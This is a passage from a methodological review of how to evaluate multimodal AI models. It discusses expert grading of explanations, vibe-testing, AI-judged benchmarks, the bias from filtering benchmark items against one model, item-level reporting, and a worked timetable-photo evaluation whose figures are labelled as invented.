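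Datta and colleagues also sorted GPT-5's mistakes into types by reading its reasoning. In one case, the model missed a swelling at the lower end of a ureter (the tube from the kidney to the bladder), reported cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease. In another, it noticed two abnormal connections between bones in the foot but named only one in its final answer. The researchers suspect this happened because their prompt asked for a single diagnosis. A score would have shown only that the answer was incomplete. Datta and colleagues do not report how often each type of mistake occurred.

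Expert review can show that faults are very common. In *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, two clinicians read models' explanations of electrocardiogram images, which record the heart's electrical activity. They judged 23 of 40 explanations by GPT-4o completely incorrect, and 20 of 37 by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The most thorough review so far is probably in *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, October 2026). A senior orthopaedic surgeon graded 224 answers by seven leading models to 32 real patient cases, and a panel of 19 physicians independently reviewed every grade. The researchers report that models stop reading an image at the first finding and rely on a misleading history over correct imaging. The second fault resembles what Buckley and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4V Turbo a fictional colleague's advice. But the cases are deliberately unusual,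 and 28 remain private, so other clinicians can check the grading in only four.

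## Studies and procedures that combine the two approaches

Some studies have clinicians grade a model's explanations, which adds judgement to a benchmark that would otherwise only count right answers. Others start from informal tests and add fixed rules, larger samples and scores, as the MME-CoF benchmark did after the Veo 3 showcase.

### Making informal tests systematic

Many people choose a model by trying it on their own tasks, which is called vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people about it and found that 82% had tested models this way. They also found that 86% had come across a model that felt different from what its benchmark scores suggested, though this counts anyone who had noticed a mismatch even once. The researchers recruited through sites such as X and Reddit, and 92% of respondents used AI every day, so the figures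 are weak evidence about ordinary users.

The team then analysed 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, which they chose for variety rather than as a representative sample. The testers adapted both their questions and how they judged the answers. For instance, a traveller in a hurry might ask for a bus time in five words and dislike a correct answer buried in a paragraph, while someone planning a week of journeys might prefer the longer answer.

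To see whether such choices matter, Itzhak and colleagues wrote profiles of four users and compared models on 100 short Python problems from an existing benchmark. If only one of two answers passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise AI judges chose between them by the criteria in the user's profile. The models received each problem in its original wording, in neutral rewrites, and in rewrites fitted to the user. This was GPT-5.1's win rate over GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model:

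| User profile | Original prompts | Neutral rewrites | Prompts fitted to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The original prompts were the same for every user, so the first column shows the effect of the criteria alone. GPT-5.1 almost always lost when the judges had a beginner in mind and almost always won when they had an advanced developer in mind. The last column adds the effect of tailoring the prompts to the user. The original prompts did not mention a beginner, and GPT-5.1 tended to answer them concisely, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote more like a tutor. GPT-5.1 seems to have adapted once the prompt described what the beginner needed.

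These results come from text-only coding tasks with a single reply, so they don't show how large the effect would be with images. The AI judges included both of the competing models, and GPT-5.1 also wrote the fitted prompts, although rewrites by another model gave mostly similar results. Six graduate students checked 32 of the easier comparisons. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but the check was inconclusive for the fitted prompts, which only eight of the comparisons used. Human judgments therefore give some support for the effect of the criteria, but the evidence for the rise from 3% to 77% comes almost entirely from AI judges.

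### Scoring open-ended questions about images

Two multimodal benchmarks keep the open-ended requests of an informal test but score every answer. For the first, *Vibe-Eval*, Padlewski, Bain and colleagues (2024) had coworkers at the AI company Reka write 269 prompts, mostly about their own photographs and screenshots. Two rounds of reviewers checked each prompt and its reference answer. The team did not define task categories beforehand because it wanted variety to emerge naturally.

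Reka Core, Reka's largest model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer. In one item, a pair of scissors lies along a tape measure from about the 113 cm mark to the 130 cm mark. Reka Core answered that the scissors were 20 cm long and started at zero. As judge, it gave its own answer a 2 because the answer included an attempt to use the tape. A gallery of demonstrations could have left this item out, but in a benchmark it counts towards the scores of all 13 models tested.

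Padlewski and colleagues report that the AI judge and human raters preferred the same answer in 94% of comparisons on the ordinary prompts. This figure excludes every comparison that either called a tie. The AI judge called 78% of comparisons ties, so the figure is based on at most 22% of them. While reading the models' outputs, the researchers also found some mistakes in their reference answers that two rounds of review had missed.

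The second benchmark, *MLLM-Bench* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025), has 420 questions about images, ten for each of 42 abilities, and each question has its own one to three marking criteria. One photograph shows a woman between the basketball players Yao Ming and Shaquille O'Neal, and the model has to estimate her height. The criteria require the model to use the men's known heights for comparison and to arrive at 165 to 175 cm. Unlike a single reference answer, these criteria allow for different wordings and a range of estimates.

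With these criteria, the AI judge GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the majority of four human raters in 88.0% of comparisons, and without them in 82.8%. Criteria also helped a text-only judge that received a list of the objects in the image, but not one that received a written description of it. The criteria are subjective, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, and another author might have accepted 160 cm. The judge also changed about a fifth of its votes when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

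The scores are win rates against an older model, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, so they don't always show how good the answers are. For the woman's height, one model estimated about 3 feet and another "around 5 feet or less". The judge correctly preferred the second answer, but 5 feet is only 152 cm, so that answer also missed the required range. To find out how often a model satisfies the criteria, an evaluator would have to mark each answer separately.

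### Items kept because a model failed them

Many of the first Vibe-Eval prompts were too easy, so the team added a hard set of 100 prompts, all of which Reka Core had answered at least partly wrong. Reka Core came third of 13 models on the 169 ordinary prompts with 62.8%, 3.6 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus. It came eighth on the hard set with 38.2%, 3.6 points behind Claude 3 Opus. Human raters also placed it third on the ordinary prompts, but seventh on the hard ones.

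Padlewski and colleagues expected this and marked the score with a warning. A set of questions chosen because one model failed them captures that model's particular weaknesses, along with questions it got wrong by chance. The questions were not filtered this way for the other models. This selection is the reverse of that in the comparison between GPT-4V and Gemini, where the cases came from a report on GPT-4V's interesting answers.

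The same selection weakens another of the team's findings. They noticed that small models solved some hard prompts that four of the largest models had failed, and suggested that larger models may rely too much on language. For example, two small models correctly identified the colour of a hat as blue. But anyone who collects questions that the large models got wrong, then looks for any small model that got them right, will find a few lucky guesses. To test the idea, the researchers would need new prompts chosen without regard to which models had failed them.

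Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this bias on four text-only datasets. They removed the items that simple classifiers could predict from a model's internal features, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Every model except the weakest ones, which had no room to fall, dropped several places in the ranking when it was the filter. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. With the strongest filter, every model scored below 45% on one dataset, where guessing would score 33%, so a few questions could decide a model's rank.

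Selecting questions that one model gets wrong is a way to find harder questions. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) asked people to write questions about images that one model would answer incorrectly. A wide range of other models also did badly on these questions. Such a set can be useful for studying what models find difficult, but it is unfair to rank the model used to select the questions on it.

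The filter also tends to keep faulty questions. Phang and colleagues found that human annotators disagreed more often about the questions that survived filtering. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 candidate questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model solves 90% of the sound ones. If the benchmark keeps only the questions where the model's answer differs from the reference answer, about 980 sound questions remain, along with nearly all of the 200 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% to about 17%.

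Something similar may have happened in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a partly multimodal benchmark of very difficult questions. Contributors could submit a question with an exact answer only if every model in the entry check got it wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the benchmark's physics questions, 16 of which had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Without a review of the rejected questions, it is unclear how many of these errors are due to the entry check and how many to the difficulty of writing such questions.

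Filtering can also miss questions that it was meant to remove. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, removed questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges if Claude Haiku 4.5 could often pick the right option without seeing the question. When tested the same way on the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.6 still scored 52%. The exam has no images, but benchmark builders face the same risk if they filter out questions by testing only one model without the images.

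Benchmark builders can reduce these problems by filtering questions with several models and leaving those models out of the ranking. They should also report results on an unfiltered set, as Padlewski and colleagues did, and have people check the answers to the remaining questions. Even then, they will need to replace a hard set regularly, because later models will solve it.

### Reporting examples so that readers can interpret them

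Presenters can choose examples at random so that they represent a model's usual output. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), a study of text generators, drew every displayed text at random from a fixed bank of 1,024 outputs, without inspecting or filtering any. These examples exposed a fault in the usual scores. Simple tricks that produced lists of words or repeating loops scored at least as well as trained models, but anyone who reads the samples can see which texts are proper English.

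A random sample has to be large enough to show the faults that matter. Fifty random outputs have a 92% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of outputs, but only a 39% chance for a fault that affects 1%. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* reports from its user study that researchers inspect only hundreds of images even when a model has produced hundreds of thousands, and that relatively few publish large uncurated sets. A random sample of 300 images has about a 26% chance of including a fault that affects one in 1,000.

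Presenters who select examples can state how many attempts they made. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) did this for some of its pictures, with labels such as "Best of 5" and "Best of ~16". Readers can infer from these labels that OpenAI discarded most of the attempts, but not whether the discarded images were nearly as good or useless. A label such as "3 of 16 attempts met the request" would show how often the model succeeded, but readers would still not know how many prompts OpenAI tried before choosing the one shown.

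A presenter who shows failures beside successes should also give the failure rate. If a company shows three of each from a model that succeeds 95% of the time, readers may think it fails half the time. The failures, too, should be chosen at random, since a presenter could otherwise pick the most forgivable ones.

Benchmark builders can make their scores more informative by publishing the result for every item. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) give two examples of overall scores that concealed where a system failed. One system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but it was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin, compared with 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Another system, for breast cancer screening, did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found.

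Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers break down scores by features likely to affect performance, design benchmarks to vary those features, and publish each system's result on each item along with the item's labels. Readers could then recalculate a score for their own purposes. For example, a bus company whose timetables nearly all have small print could look up the success rate on items with small print. The practice was rare, and they cite a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results.

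Item-level results can also reveal faults in a benchmark. In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to single questions in MMLU, a text-only benchmark, with their scores on the rest of it. For one question the correlation was −0.45, so models that scored higher on the rest tended to get it wrong. A wrong answer key or an ambiguous question could cause this, and someone has to read the question to find out. The team has started OpenEval, a public repository of item-level data.

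More detail also creates more chances to find false patterns. Someone who divides 900 results by lighting, language, print size and a dozen other features will probably find a group on which the model scores poorly just by chance. Burnell and colleagues therefore advise researchers to correct for multiple comparisons and, where possible, to name the important features before they look at the results.

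### A worked procedure for timetable photographs

Suppose a bus operator wants to know whether a model can answer passengers' questions from photographs of timetables. All the figures in this example are invented. The evaluators plan six steps:

| Step | What the evaluators do | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | Try 30 photographs with any prompts they like | The model can do the task at least once, and some ideas are worth testing |
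| Predict | Write down a hypothesis and the rules of the test | No claim about the model, but a safeguard for the later steps |
| Sample | Draw 400 new photographs at random from a named source | Claims about photographs from that source |
| Measure | Use three wordings and run each five times per photograph | A success rate, a difference between groups, and the effect of wording |
| Remove the images | Repeat all the requests without the photographs | Whether the score depends on the photographs |
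| Read | Read 50 random successes and 50 random failures | The kinds of error, and whether the scoring is sound |

During exploration, the model reads 15 of 18 one-column timetables correctly, but only 4 of 12 that print weekday and Saturday departures in two columns. The evaluators suspect that it sometimes reads the wrong column. They publish a dated prediction that its success rate will be at least 10 percentage points lower on two-column timetables. They also fix the three wordings, the acceptable ways of writing a time, and a rule that refusals count as wrong.

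The operator's maintenance archive has 9,400 photographs that inspectors took in the first half of 2026, one for each stop. The evaluators remove any they have already used and use a program to draw 400 of the rest at random. Two people independently record the correct answer for each photograph, and a third settles disagreements. Inspectors work mostly in daylight, so the results will not cover photographs that passengers take at night.

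The 400 photographs, three wordings and five runs produce 6,000 replies, of which 72% are correct. Accuracy is 74%, 73% and 69% for the three wordings. The model succeeds on 80% of the 240 one-column timetables and 60% of the 160 two-column ones, a gap of 20 points. This estimate is least precise if the model always succeeds or always fails on a given photograph. Even then, the 95% interval for the gap is about 11 to 29 points, which supports the prediction.

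This result does not prove that the second column causes the errors. Two-column timetables might hang at busier stops and have smaller print. To isolate the effect of the second column, the evaluators could typeset the same departures in both layouts at the same print size and compare the answers.

Without the photographs, the model gives the right time in 3% of replies, so the evaluators can rule out memory and guessing as the main source of the 72% score.

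Finally, the evaluators read 50 of the 4,320 replies marked correct and 50 of the 1,680 marked wrong, all chosen at random. Of the 50 marked wrong, 29 concern two-column timetables, and in 20 of these the model gave the time printed in the same row of the other column. This is good evidence, independent of the model's own account of its reasoning, that the model reads the wrong column. Three of the 50 were in fact correct, and the recorded answer was wrong. If this share holds for all 1,680, the true success rate is nearly 74%.

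For four of the 50 correct replies, both columns show the same time, so the model would have been marked correct even if it had read the wrong column. These replies would still help a passenger, but they aren't evidence that the model can tell the columns apart. Checking replies about a medical scan this way would require specialists, as in the studies of GPT-4V's explanations.

The evaluators also notice that seven of the failures involve a footnote letter for buses that run only during school terms. This suggests a new hypothesis, which they need new photographs to test.

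### Why the first 30 photographs cannot test the hypothesis

The evaluators thought of the two columns because of the pattern in the first 30 photographs, so those photographs were bound to fit the idea. The gap was 50 points in those photographs and 20 in the new sample. Such drops are common because people are more likely to notice a difference when chance has exaggerated it.

The evaluators could also have noticed many other patterns, such as an effect of glare, coloured headings or the 12-hour clock. Suppose there are 20 features they would have noticed, none has a real effect, and each has an independent 5% chance of producing a striking difference among 30 photographs. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the evaluators then predict a single pattern in new photographs, that prediction has only a 5% chance of succeeding by luck.

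The same rule applies to prompts and settings, because the best of several scores tends to be too high. The experiments in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) confirm this. If the evaluators try ten wordings of a prompt on the 30 photographs and keep the best three, they should report how those three perform on the 400 new photographs.

Evaluators who cannot get new photographs can set aside some of those they have before looking at any. Xu and colleagues used the same approach to check their correction for leaderboard scores. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks in two, used one half to pick the winning model and the other to estimate its real score, and repeated this with 200 different splits. The estimate is unbiased only because the second half played no part in picking the model. If evaluators revise their hypothesis after looking at the reserved photographs, those photographs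 become exploratory data too.

Writing down the rules beforehand matters even when the data are new. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) describes three comparisons of AI generators that the researchers registered before running them. A rater chose between outputs without knowing which generator had made them, and nobody looked at the results until voting had ended. The main generator won 65% of the time with ties excluded, but 60.5% with each tie counted as half a win. Because the researchers had registered the rule on ties in advance, readers need not suspect that they chose it to get the higher figure.

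### What the procedure costs

Most of the cost in the timetable example is labour. Two people who each spend three minutes per photograph need 40 hours in total to record the 400 correct answers. Two readers who each spend five minutes on each of the 100 selected replies need about 17 hours in total. That pace is realistic, since the students who checked the coding answers for Itzhak and colleagues made 12 comparisons in about an hour. Exploration, planning, writing the scoring program and settling disagreements might take another 23 hours. At $30 an hour, the 80 hours cost $2,400, while 12,000 requests at one cent each cost $120.

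Open-ended questions take more work, because someone has to write the criteria. Ge and colleagues paid six people to collect the questions for MLLM-Bench over two weeks. In the first round of review, the six revised 242 images, 221 instructions and 133 sets of criteria, out of 420 of each. They needed two more rounds, and still revised 24 sets of criteria in the last one.

With video, computing can cost more than labour. At $0.20 per second for Veo 3.1, 6,000 eight-second videos would cost $9,600, and people might have to watch them all. Running each wording once instead of five times would reduce the cost to $1,920. The estimate of the overall rate would be almost as precise if most of the variation is between pictures.

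Cutting the number of pictures reduces precision more. Using 200 timetable photographs instead of 400 would save 20 hours of recording correct answers, but the interval around the 20-point gap would widen from about 9 points either way to about 13. The true gap could be as small as 7 points, so the evaluators could no longer say it was at least 10.
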